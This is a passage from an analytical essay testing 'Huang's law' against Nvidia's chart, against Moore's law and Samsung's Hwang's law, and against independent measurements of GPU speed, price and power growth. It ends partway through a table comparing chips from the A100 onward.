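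Dividing by four assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed. The B200's successor, the B300, is an exception, with a 4-bit peak 3.1 times its 8-bit peak. If Nvidia added the B300 to its chart, dividing by four would correct too little for the lower precision.

Del Sozzo and colleagues call mixing number formats questionable as history and plainly wrong as a basis for prediction, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Their objection to using it for prediction is convincing, but the historical objection depends on what the reader wants to know. The Next Platform argues that engineers can lower the precision without substantially hurting the performance of large language models, and anyone who does so gets a real increase in speed.

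### What would count against the law

None of the six claims came with a test. Joel Hruska, a critic quoted in The Chip Letter, came closest when he proposed to "give it a decade", reasoning that if the law is real, it will still hold in 2030. But a date is not much of a test without a metric, as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 shows. The table compares the A100 with its predecessor, the V100, released three years earlier, using the speeds, memory and power in Dally's slides and the launch prices given by The Next Platform.

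| A100 compared with the V100 | Gain in three years | Annual growth factor | Doubles every two years? | Doubles every year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on Nvidia's chart (FP16, then INT8 with sparsity) | 10.0 | 2.15 | Yes | Yes |
| FP16, with sparsity on the A100 | 5.0 | 1.71 | Yes | No |
| FP16, without sparsity | 2.5 | 1.36 | No | No |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.2 | 1.30 | No | No |
| FP16 without sparsity, per watt | 1.9 | 1.23 | No | No |
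| FP16 without sparsity, per dollar | 1.7 | 1.18 | No | No |

The same product confirms the one-year version in the first row and refutes even Mims's modest definition in the third. (Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data.)

This comparison is harsh on Nvidia, because the V100 was the first GPU with Tensor Cores and was already about six times as fast as the P100, released only a year earlier. Over the four years from the P100 to the A100, FP16 speed without sparsity rose almost 15-fold, or by a factor of 1.96 a year. A fair test therefore needs a fixed number format and more than one generation of chips.

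The forecast of December 2020 can pass or fail in the same way. From the A100's 1,248 on Dally's chart to the B200's 20,000 is a 16-fold gain in four years, exactly what annual doubling requires. But the A100 already had a 4-bit mode, running at 2,496. With 4-bit numbers and sparsity on both chips, the gain is eightfold, or 1.68 a year, and the forecast has failed. (The older chip's 4-bit numbers are integers and the newer one's are floating-point, so even this comparison is not perfectly like-for-like.)

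The term "GPU" is also loose. In his account of the thousandfold gain, Merritt separates the speed of a single GPU from the gains that come from linking many together, but Nvidia has been less strict elsewhere. One of Dally's 2023 slides labels a server with eight H100s and a peak of 32 petaFLOPS "One Big GPU". Counted as one GPU, that server is about 8,100 times as fast as the K20X, which is a growth rate of 2.46 times a year. Nvidia's 2018 brochure also compared programming the 16-GPU DGX-2 to programming "the largest GPU in the world". If any number of chips can count as one GPU, a company can meet almost any growth target by adding more chips.

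Peak speed can also understate Nvidia's progress. Dally's 2023 slides include results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests in which companies time real AI tasks. On the best of eight training tests, H100s were 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 entries 2.5 years before, a growth rate of 2.14 times a year. The peak speeds on Dally's chart differ by a factor of only 3.2. Software explains part of the gap, since it alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first results. That is 1.44 times a year, so in the best case software alone sped up an A100 bought in 2020 enough to satisfy the two-year version of the law. Mims's wording allows software gains to count, since he attributed the law to both hardware and software, but someone testing a claim about chips would want to exclude them.

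The growth rate also depends on the type of work. Huang's original 25-fold gain was for scientific simulation, which often needs 64-bit numbers. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, peak 64-bit performance among Nvidia's fastest GPUs has fallen since the H100 of 2022, as the company has given the space on its chips to AI instead. This decline doesn't invalidate the 2018 measurements, but it would make the law very hard to defend as a continuing claim about 64-bit arithmetic, even while AI speeds kept rising.

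No version of the law mentions price or power, though some of the customers Mims interviewed cared mainly about these. The founder of a company that installs cashierless checkouts told him the company could do nothing and Nvidia would still "drop our prices every year". A self-driving truck company, whose computers had to run on 5 kilowatts or less, said the performance of its Nvidia systems was doubling annually. Mims gives no measurements for either claim, but if the law failed, buyers would notice it in the prices they paid and the performance they got within a power limit.

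Nvidia's launch prices have risen steeply. The Next Platform puts the P100 at around $5,000 and reports Huang's estimate of $35,000 to $40,000 for its Blackwell successors. Dividing the 132-fold gain in speed by this seven- to eightfold price rise leaves 16 to 19 times as much speed per dollar, or a factor of 1.42 to 1.44 a year. That is barely faster than doubling every two years. The calculation leaves out the rest of the computer, which The Next Platform says makes up about half the cost of an AI training cluster. Power draw has risen less than price. Dally's slides list 300 watts for the K20X and 700 for the H100, so the thousandfold gain in speed is about 435-fold per watt, or a factor of 1.84 a year.

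The Chip Letter proposes a "weak form" of the law that avoids many of these difficulties. In this version, the performance of AI hardware initially grows faster than the doubling every two years of Moore's law, but the growth rate declines over time. This is the most plausible version, but it is very hard to refute. A slowdown confirms it as long as performance grows by more than a factor of 1.41 a year. Because it gives no timetable for the decline, even slower growth might only mean that the period it describes had ended.

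## How Huang's law differs from Moore's law

People usually state Huang's law by comparing it with Moore's law, but the two describe different things. Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. It began as a statement about cost, and the chip industry kept it going for decades, mostly by repeating one kind of improvement. Huang's law is about speed and does not cover cost. It rests mainly on one company's record since 2012 and depends on a changing mix of design improvements.

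### Transistors and speed

A chip can get faster without gaining any transistors. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), a history of how the law changed over time, gives the example of Intel's 486 processor. The 1989 model ran at 20 million instructions per second, the 1990 model at 27 million and the 1991 model at 41 million, all with the same number of transistors. Speed roughly doubled in two years, as a version of Huang's law for CPUs would predict, but there was no progress by Moore's law, which tracks the number of transistors. After Dennard scaling failed, transistor counts instead grew faster than CPU speed.

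People have long used the term "Moore's law" for growth in both transistor counts and performance. By the 1990s, according to Mollick, they applied it to the density of memory chips, the number of transistors on a processor and the speed of a processor. The three grew at similar rates, so this caused few problems. In 2018 Huang used the term to mean growth in performance, which explains the benchmark he chose.

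### Ten times in five years

Huang's benchmark for Moore's law, a tenfold gain every five years, works out to a doubling every 18 months. A doubling every two years gives a 5.7-fold gain over the same period. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that density doubled about every 26 months.

| Doubling time for Moore's law | Growth in five years | Huang's 25-fold gain divided by this growth |
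|---|---|---|
| 18 months (Huang's benchmark) | 10 | 2.5 |
| 24 months (Moore's 1975 forecast) | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 26 months (memory chips, Mollick) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The 18-month figure was standard in the popular press, but nobody Mollick spoke to could trace its source. It is usually credited to David House, an Intel executive, who accounted for transistors becoming faster as well as more numerous. That makes it a sensible benchmark for GPU speed, though it overstates CPU progress, which had fallen below that rate well before 2013.

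The two-year version of Huang's law, as Mims defined it, requires AI chips to improve by a factor of only 1.41 a year, which is slower than the 1.58 implied by Huang's own benchmark for Moore's law. A line of chips that improved by 50% a year would therefore satisfy Mims's definition but fall behind Moore's law as Huang described it, gaining 7.6-fold in five years rather than about tenfold.

### Cost

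In 1965 Moore was looking for the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Mollick explains that cost came first because integrated circuits were competing with circuits that workers wired together from separate parts, and researchers assumed they could build much larger chips whenever it paid to do so. Moore thought a chip with 65,000 components could be made with the manufacturing precision that Fairchild and its rivals already had, so the open question was when it would be worth making.

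Unlike Moore's law, Huang's law does not take cost into account, so the seven- to eightfold rise in the launch price of Nvidia's top GPU between the P100 and Blackwell does not affect the claim of a thousandfold gain.

The version of Moore's law that most people quote today doesn't mention cost either, so the contrast with it is less sharp. Mollick writes that by 1975 chips could do things that no collection of separate parts could, so the old economic argument was no longer relevant and Moore explained the trend through technology instead. Computing still got cheaper for buyers, partly because makers of interchangeable memory chips had to compete on price. According to HotHardware, newer process nodes usually no longer bring the cost savings that earlier ones did.

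Huang told TechCrunch that Moore's law mattered because it drove down the cost of computing, and that better performance would do the same for inference, in remarks excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*. This is plausible, but the cost of inference also depends on what Nvidia charges for its chips. A company with few close competitors has less reason than the memory makers had to pass its gains on to customers.

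### A timetable for an industry

Moore's law described an industry, so it could hold even when individual companies failed. Mollick's best example is the 64K memory chip, which stored 65,536 bits and came to market around 1980. American firms tried to build it with new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their existing 16K designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took over the market, so the 64K generation arrived on time. Mollick argues that before international competition, the American delays would have pushed back the whole generation.

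The same competition also hurt companies that were too ambitious. The cost of making a memory chip fell steeply as production grew, so whoever started first could soon undercut everyone else. A firm that delayed a chip to add better technology lost out as surely as a slow one.

Moore's law was not always a target. Looking back on his 1975 forecast, Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." By the mid-1980s, people in the chip industry closely identified the industry's pace with the law.

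Brooks describes how memory makers and computer designers both used Moore's law to plan. Memory makers knew when customers would expect the next size of chip, and so when to have samples ready for engineers designing new machines. Those engineers could work out a couple of years ahead how much memory would fit on a circuit board, how fast the processor would be and how much disk space they could afford, and then design a computer around parts that did not exist yet.

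The timetable also served Intel in particular, which Moore co-founded in 1968. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not keep to the law alone, because it needed other companies to develop the materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and created national and later international roadmaps that set the direction and pace of development. Lécuyer credits this strategy with helping Intel to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. In 2016, HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* relayed a *Nature* report that the next edition of the roadmap would for the first time acknowledge that Moore's law was nearing its end.

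Nvidia resembles Intel in one respect, since it relies on other companies to make its chips and supply their memory. In 2024 it published plans up to 2027 for its GPUs and the links between them. Memory makers and data-centre builders can prepare for those products much as computer designers once prepared for the next memory chip.

Nvidia's product roadmap is a weaker commitment than Moore's law was. It lists product names and release dates but sets no growth rate that every generation has to meet, and Nvidia can revise it on its own. A memory maker that fell behind lost its customers to a competitor with an interchangeable chip, whereas customers whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs can't switch as easily if Nvidia falls behind. The roadmap may coordinate Nvidia's suppliers and customers, but it puts much less pressure on Nvidia than Moore's law put on memory makers.

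In a column excerpted in Slashdot's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law*, Mims compared Nvidia to Intel, which was a main driver of Moore's law but needed hundreds of other companies to sustain it. He expected Arm and others to contribute to Huang's law in the same way, but the growth rates that made the law famous all come from Nvidia's products.

### Samsung's "Hwang's law"

Hwang's law, an earlier law with an almost identical name, also rested on one company. *Samsung Unveils World's First 64-Gigabit Flash Memory Chip* (Kim, 2007) reports that Hwang Chang-gyu, head of Samsung's semiconductor division, claimed in 2002 that memory density would double every year. Samsung called this the New Memory Growth Model. In *Semiconductor memories for IT era*, Hwang (2003) argued that demand would continue because servers would keep needing denser memory.

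The evidence came from flash memory. Samsung's announcement *Industry's First 60-Nanometer 8-Gigabit NAND Flash Memory* (2004) lists a doubling every year, from 256 megabits in 1999 to 8 gigabits in 2004. In 2007 the company unveiled a 64-gigabit chip, a 256-fold increase since 1999, or eight doublings in eight years.

Hwang spoke of the whole industry, but Samsung supplied the proof each year by announcing chips that were not yet on sale. *Samsung Produces 60-Nanometer 8-Gigabit NAND Flash Memory* (2006) reports that the company developed the 8-gigabit chip in September 2004 and began mass production only in July 2006. According to Kim, Samsung planned to mass-produce the 64-gigabit chip in the second half of 2009.

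The yearly doubling then stopped. Six more doublings after 2007 would have produced a 4,096-gigabit chip in 2013. The chip Samsung introduced that year, the first to stack memory cells in vertical layers, held 128 gigabits. Engadget's *Samsung ships first 3D vertical NAND flash, defies memory scaling limits* (2013) noted that this capacity was not new. Samsung (2015) announced mass production of a 256-gigabit successor two years later.

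A fairer comparison uses only chips in mass production. Their capacity rose from 8 gigabits in July 2006 to 256 gigabits in August 2015, a 32-fold increase in nine years, or a doubling about every 1.8 years. Flash memory therefore kept improving at roughly the pace of Moore's law after Hwang's law had failed. This is a single precedent from a different kind of chip, but it shows that one company can meet a yearly target for eight years without establishing a lasting trend.

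### One process or many designs

Moore's law lasted so long because engineers could repeat the same step. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a one from a zero. Brooks compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The answer is still clear after the pile is halved, so the halving can be repeated until only a single grain is left. In each round, manufacturers shrink the features on a chip by the same 29%. After 25 rounds, the features are about 5,800 times smaller and the chip holds about 34 million times as many components.

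Before 1975, however, Moore's law also relied on a mixture of sources, of which cleverer layouts were the most important. Moore expected layout improvements to run out around 1980, when a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, would leave almost no wasted space. According to Mollick, these chips failed because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore's law then became steadier, because the density of memory chips now depended on finer lines and larger chips, which both improved at a fairly constant pace.

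Huang's law is more like the early Moore's law. Each new processor needs what Merritt's summary of a talk by Dally calls "fresh ingredients", and Nvidia has to invent and test them. The Tensor Cores added to the V100 were one such ingredient. Nvidia could enlarge and refine them in later chips, but it could get the gain from first introducing matrix multiplication units only once.

A mixture of improvements can still outpace a single process for a long time. A reader commenting on The Chip Letter recalls that disk storage outpaced Moore's law for many years because engineers could improve the recording material, the heads, the encoding, the spacing of the tracks and the number of platters. But past growth is a less reliable guide to future growth when each improvement has a different source.

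### The length of the record

Moore's law has a longer record than Huang's law. Chips with 30 billion transistors still matched Moore's 1975 forecast in 2017, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017). At a doubling every two years, those 42 years contain 21 doublings. Nvidia's series for AI begins in 2012 and covered less than eight years when Mims published his definition. Joel Hruska rejected the idea in ExtremeTech that September. He called the new law premature and pointed out that Moore's law had been running for about 16 years before it got its name. According to The Chip Letter in 2025, eleven years of data are enough to give Huang some credit.

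The gap looks smaller when measured in doublings, since Nvidia claims ten in ten years, but its chart contains only seven GPUs, and several of the doublings come from changes in number format. The record also lies entirely within one boom, which began with deep learning in 2012 and gave Nvidia ever more money and reason to build faster AI chips. Moore's law held under more varied conditions. According to Mollick, chipmakers in the 1970s used at least 11 competing families of circuits, most of which turned out to be dead ends.

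The record of Moore's law is also less consistent than it looks. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he could not find any products from those years that came close to what was technically possible. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in 1977 without this explanation, so readers saw nearly twenty years of smooth growth. Mollick regards Moore's law as a series of laws, each revised to suit its time. Only the version with a doubling time of about two years has a long record, which starts in the late 1970s.

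### Hruska's dependence argument

Hruska's main objection does not depend on the length of the record. He argued in 2020 that Huang's law "can't exist independently of Moore's Law", in words that The Chip Letter quotes. His reasoning has three premises:

1. Most of Nvidia's gains in AI performance arrived with a new process node.
2. New nodes are bringing smaller improvements than they used to.
3. Engineers will struggle to make up the difference by getting more work out of each transistor.

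It follows that AI performance will grow more slowly as Moore's law runs into trouble, and that Huang's law can't replace it.

The timing of the gains in Nvidia's own chart supports the first premise. Hruska found only two steps without a new node, from the K20X to the M40 and from the V100 to the Q8000. Charted performance rose 3.6-fold over those two steps combined and 87-fold over the three steps with a new node. But Nvidia also made major design changes in those three steps. The V100 was 5.9 times as fast as the P100, and a new node at best roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, so most of that gain must have come from Tensor Cores.

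For the second premise, Hruska cited TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, which had forecast only limited performance improvements at 5 nm and below. But he also thought transistor density was still growing at close to its historical pace. If so, designers were still getting many more transistors from each new node, even if each transistor was little faster than before, and could use them to add arithmetic units, within the limits set by heat. The premise is therefore much stronger for the speed of transistors than for their number.

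Comparing the V100 with the H100 tests the third premise. Peak FP16 performance without sparsity rose from 125 to 989 teraFLOPS between 2017 and 2022, or 7.9-fold. The number of transistors rose from 21 billion to 80 billion, or 3.8-fold. Performance per transistor therefore rose 2.1-fold, or about 16% a year. Most of the performance growth in this like-for-like comparison went along with having more transistors.

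A slower Moore's law helps specialized chips in one way. Brooks recalls several unconventional computers, including the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, that failed because ordinary computers soon overtook them. As long as CPUs improved quickly, a company that spent years on an unusual design risked finishing too late. That risk fell when CPU progress slowed, and building chips for a single kind of work became more attractive. Hruska's argument leaves out this effect.

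### Dally's estimate and The Chip Letter's reply

Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain seems to refute Hruska. Dally attributed only a factor of 2.5 to Nvidia's move from 28 nm to 5 nm over the decade. Without that move, the gain would still have been 400-fold, or 1.82 times a year. The Chip Letter concludes that Huang's law depends only partly on Moore's law, and that progress without new nodes would have been slower but still dramatic.

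The Chip Letter also puts the contribution of new nodes at one fortieth of the total. Dividing 2.5 by 1,000 gives one four-hundredth, but neither fraction is a useful measure because the factors multiply. Counting doublings is better. A factor of 2.5 is about 1.3 of the ten doublings that make up a factor of 1,000, or 13%.

Even 13% may be far too low, depending on what Dally's factor includes. The number of transistors on Nvidia's largest GPU rose 3.8-fold between 2017 and 2022 alone, so a factor of 2.5 for the whole decade can't cover all the extra transistors. Much of what they made possible must appear in the breakdown as a gain from better design. Tensor Cores, for example, count as a design improvement, but new nodes provided much of the chip space they take up.

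### Dividing the credit

There is no unique way to separate the two contributions, as a hypothetical chip shows. Suppose the old node allows 10 billion transistors and the new node 20 billion. The old design uses only ordinary cores and does 1 trillion operations per second per billion transistors. The new design needs 8 billion transistors for ordinary cores and other parts, and fills the rest with matrix units, which do 10 trillion operations per second per billion transistors. AI programs run entirely on the matrix units.

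On the old node, the new design has only 2 billion transistors left for matrix units. On the new node it has 12 billion. The speeds, in trillions of operations per second, are:

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Old node | 10 | 20 |
| New node | 20 | 120 |

Changing both the node and the design makes the chip 12 times as fast. If we count the node first, it doubles the speed from 10 to 20, and the new design then raises it sixfold to 120. Counting the design first swaps these factors, and both calculations are correct. Either change alone doubles the speed, so the two separate effects explain a factor of four. The remaining factor of three exists only because the company made both changes.

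Dally's breakdown resembles the calculation that starts with the node and credits the joint gain to design. Hruska asks what would happen if new nodes stopped helping. In this example, the speed would reach 20 instead of 120. One could also split the gain evenly, giving each change a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12, but that would be an accounting convention rather than a finding about the chip.

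The two steps that Nvidia took without a new node are more useful evidence. From the K20X in 2012 to the M40 in 2015, peak FP32 performance rose 1.7-fold, or 1.20 times a year, which is slower than a doubling every two years. From the V100 to the Q8000, the charted speed doubled in one year, but the chart also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could explain the whole gain. Better design at a fixed number format did not keep up with Moore's law in either case. However, these are only two cases, and Nvidia may have saved its biggest design changes for new nodes, which provided the transistors those changes needed.

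## What measurements of GPU progress show

Nearly every growth rate quoted for Huang's law comes from Nvidia, which chose the chips, number formats and years to compare. Three groups of outside researchers have measured GPU progress on larger sets of chips, and none of them finds that performance doubles every year. They disagree about whether it doubles every two years, which requires growth of 41% a year. Their estimates of growth in peak speed range from 23% to 73% a year.

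### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

The highest estimates come from Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, who collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025 for data centres rather than gaming PCs. They took most of the numbers from Nvidia's documents, filled gaps from online databases, and worked out some values that Nvidia no longer publishes.

The researchers compared GPUs using the same number format, with two exceptions. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, and programs emulated it on 32-bit units, so for those years the researchers used FP32 speed as FP16 speed. They also counted TF32, the 19-bit format that Tensor Cores use in place of FP32, as FP32. For chips with Tensor Cores, they counted only the Tensor Cores' speed. They counted two pieces of silicon as one GPU if Nvidia sold them as one.

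| Property | Growth a year, all 102 GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth a year, best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 | |
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 69% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 | 58% |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 | 23% |
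| Power | 5% | 15 | 9% |

GPU performance at 16 and 32 bits has clearly grown faster than the two-year version requires. Intel's desktop processors improved even faster, by slightly more than 69% a year, in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. GPUs have come close to that pace while getting more expensive and using more power.

Measurements give less support to the original 2018 claim, which was about scientific simulations. It implies growth of 90% a year, but the chips' peak speed in the 64-bit format that many simulations need grew by 40% a year at best, or by 20% on GPUs with few 64-bit units. Huang's figure also included better software, which could explain part of the difference.

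Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 had a peak of 0.35 teraFLOPS and could fetch 77 gigabytes a second. The B300 of 2025 reaches 2,250 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 7,700 gigabytes a second, which is about 6,400 times the arithmetic speed and 100 times the bandwidth. The C870 could do 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the B300 can do about 290. A program that spends its time waiting for data therefore speeds up by only 23 to 30% a year with new chips, too little for even the two-year version of Huang's law.

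Del Sozzo and colleagues also checked Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years, which works out to 138% a year. Their own highest estimate is 73%. They object to Nvidia's mixing of number formats and its small selection of chips.

Changing formats accounts for only about 40 of those 65 points. With FP16 at both ends and sparsity on the newer chip, Nvidia's comparison runs from 19 teraFLOPS for the P100 to 4,500 for the B200, a 237-fold gain, or 98% a year. The other 25 points come from the choice of endpoints and period, since growth was unusually fast in the years when Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. For customers who could use sparsity, 16-bit speed did almost double every year over those eight years.

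### Slower estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power, data and money behind AI, reports much slower growth. Its dataset covers AI chips from many companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei. It includes a GPU or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) if someone has trained a notable AI model on it or a major cloud company rents it out for AI work. Epoch AI finds growth of 36% a year at 16 bits, which means doubling every 2.3 years, and a similar trend at 32 bits. Both rates are too slow for the two-year version of Huang's law.

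This estimate has changed little as new chips have come out. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also found a doubling every 2.3 years, using 47 chips. In 2025 The Chip Letter quoted slightly slower growth of 32% a year from the same group. The 2023 study also found that memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1, which agrees with the MIT researchers' finding that memory is falling behind.

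An earlier Epoch AI study directly compared Huang's law with trends in 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, mostly using 32-bit speed. Speed doubled every 2.31 years across all the GPUs and every 2.00 years among 26 that researchers had used for notable AI systems. Epoch AI took Huang's law to mean a 25-fold gain every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years, and called it "strongly overstated".

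That verdict is fair if someone uses Huang's 25-fold gain as a growth rate for GPUs in general. But Huang's claim was about scientific programs, and Epoch AI compared it with the peak speed of hundreds of graphics cards over fifteen years, which is not a fair test of it. Epoch AI acknowledged that some of the study's comparisons were not like-for-like.

The slowest estimate comes from the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who studied GPUs as part of their research on generative AI and productivity. They found that speed grew by 23% a year while prices fell by 1%, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Baily's team used data from TechPowerUp, an online catalogue that covers GPUs for laptops and gaming PCs as well as data centres.

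### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about Tensor Cores. The MIT researchers treat them as the successor to ordinary cores and put both on one trend line. Epoch AI treats the two separately and estimates, from limited data, that moving from FP32 on ordinary cores to FP16 on Tensor Cores makes a chip about ten times as fast. Baily and colleagues leave Tensor Cores out.

Epoch AI's own figures for Nvidia's chips show how much this matters. The table below uses only 16-bit speeds without sparsity, in teraFLOPS.

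| Units counted | Start | End | Total gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores | P100, April 2016: 21 | H100, September 2022: 130 | 6.2 | 33% |
| Tensor Cores | V100, June 2017: 120 | B300, August 2025: 2,500 | 21 | 45% |
| Fastest available | P100, April 2016: 21 | B300, August 2025: 2,500 | 119 | 67% |

The company and number format are the same in every row, but the growth rate doubles from the first row to the last. Ordinary cores improved too slowly to meet the two-year version of Huang's law, while Tensor Cores only just met it. The 67% in the last row also includes the gain from switching from ordinary cores to Tensor Cores.

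The MIT approach is better for a history of what AI developers could buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that both kinds of unit compete for space on the chip, so a designer can reduce one to fit more of the other. Nvidia did this with the B300, which has few 64-bit cores. A measure that covers only the ordinary cores would include the reduction but leave out what Nvidia gained from it.

But pooling spreads a single jump over the whole period. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years multiplies each year's growth factor by 10^(1/18), or about 1.14. Dividing the MIT study's annual growth factor of 1.62 by this leaves about 1.43, so without the jump, annual growth would fall from 62% to about 43%, closing most of the gap with Epoch AI's 36%. The real effect may be larger, because a jump near the middle of a period steepens a fitted line more than one at either end, and Tensor Cores arrived in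 2017, close to the midpoint.

Epoch AI's data also does not fully separate ordinary cores from Tensor Cores. Its series for ordinary 16-bit speed lists the H100 at 130 teraFLOPS but the B200 at 2,200, which is also its figure for the B200's Tensor Cores. Switching from ordinary cores to Tensor Cores near the end of the series makes growth look too fast. If Epoch AI fitted its trend to these entries, the true growth rate for ordinary cores is probably below 36%.

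The measured rate of progress also depends on which chips are compared. Launch prices for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have risen by 15% a year, so part of their improvement comes from Nvidia building more expensive products. Laptop GPUs are limited by consumers' budgets and by how well a laptop can cool them. Baily and colleagues measured how much faster a typical GPU becomes at a nearly constant price, rather than how much faster Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have become.

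Epoch AI saw a version of this problem in its own results. The 26 GPUs that AI researchers used improved faster than the full set, and Epoch AI suspected the reason was that laboratories had begun to spend more on their chips. It therefore trusted the slower rate for all GPUs more. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI's broad dataset gives too much weight to chips that hardly anyone uses.

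The MIT dataset has a milder form of the same fault. It counts each variant of a chip once, so the K40, a 2013 GPU, appears six times. Epoch AI's price study treated near-identical versions as one model. Counting variants can't have inflated the MIT result much, because performance improved even faster when only the best GPU of each year was included.

All three groups measured peak performance, as Nvidia does. Nvidia calculates its peaks at the chip's boost clock, a speed the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. The studies therefore correct for Nvidia's choice of chips and formats but do not measure how close real programs come to the peak.

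| Chips and measure of speed | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) | Doubles every two years? | Doubles every year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP16 with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP16 | 62% | 1.43 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP32 | 51% | 1.67 | Yes | No |
| 26 GPUs used for notable AI systems, FP32 | 41% | 2.00 | Borderline | No |
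| AI chips from many makers, FP16, Tensor Core gain kept apart | 36% | 2.3 | No | No |
| 470 GPUs of all kinds, FP32 | 35% | 2.31 | No | No |
| GPUs of all kinds, FP32, without Tensor Cores | 23% | 3.3 | No | No |

Mims wrote about "the silicon chips that power artificial intelligence", which today are mostly data-centre chips running on their Tensor Cores or equivalents. On that reading, the top rows are the relevant ones, and the two-year version holds for them but not for GPUs in general.

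### Speed per dollar and per watt

The studies agree much more closely on speed per dollar than on speed alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, and they list Epoch AI's figure as 30%. For 32-bit speed alone, the two growth rates are 23 percentage points apart. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved faster than other chips, but their prices also rose faster, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

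MIT estimates that 16-bit performance per dollar grows 41% a year, doubling every 2.03 years, which is slightly slower than the two-year version of Huang's law. Including sparsity raises the estimate to 50% a year. Epoch AI's estimate is again 30%.

In the larger price study, Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. It doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years, among the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar each month. Epoch AI considered doubling times below two years or above three implausible. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and one of the shorter ones relied on only nine chips.

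Baily and colleagues report that the price of a teraFLOPS fell by about 24% a year. If that is an ordinary percentage, a dollar bought 32% more speed each year. But 24 is the sum of their 23% growth in speed and 1% fall in price, which suggests that they added logarithmic rates. In that case, a dollar bought 27% more speed each year. At either rate, speed per dollar takes more than two years to double.

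Nobody knows these prices precisely. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of their 102 chips. An error of a few percentage points could push their 16-bit estimate above or below the two-year threshold, but could not make it consistent with the one-year version.

Speed per watt has improved faster than speed per dollar, because power use has grown more slowly than price. For the best Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers GPUs and TPUs from several companies and finds a doubling about every two years. A customer with a fixed supply of electricity has therefore gained more from new chips than one with a fixed budget.

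### The MIT processor database

Other researchers can now check some of these disputes using a public database of CPUs and GPUs that MIT released on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, began compiling the CPU records about five years earlier and later worked with Neil Thompson of MIT, a co-author of the study of Nvidia's GPUs. Thompson and colleagues planned to add their 102 GPUs to the database. Epoch AI, by contrast, could not publish the data behind its price study.

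In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 against a doubling every two years and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

Whether AI chips are beating Moore's law depends on the benchmark. The usual one is 41% growth a year, but transistor counts on Nvidia's largest GPUs grew by only about 31% a year between 2017 and 2022. Epoch AI's figure of 36% a year for chip speed exceeds that actual transistor growth, so AI chips can be said to outpace Moore's law even though their speed takes more than two years to double, which is too slow for the two-year version of Huang's law.

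### From the A100 to Rubin

All the long-run trends include chips released before anyone defined Huang's law, so the fast growth that inspired the law also helps to confirm it. A stricter test uses only later chips. The A100 of May 2020 is a good starting point because it was the newest GPU in Mims's evidence and in the chart that Nvidia used for its forecast that December.

By November 2026, six and a half years after the A100's launch, the one-year version requires a 90-fold gain and the two-year version at least a 9.5-fold gain. The table compares these requirements with two records. The first uses Nvidia's headline figures, whatever the number format. It starts from the 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Nvidia's chart gives for the A100, although that chip's 4-bit mode was twice as fast. The second uses FP16 figures without sparsity and starts from 312 teraFLOPS. Release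 dates up to the B300 come from Epoch AI. Nvidia's roadmap placed Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in 2026, and the Rubin row uses Nvidia's preliminary peak figures.

| GPU | Date | Gain needed to double every year | Gain needed to double every two years | Gain in Nvidia's headline speed | Gain in FP16 without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
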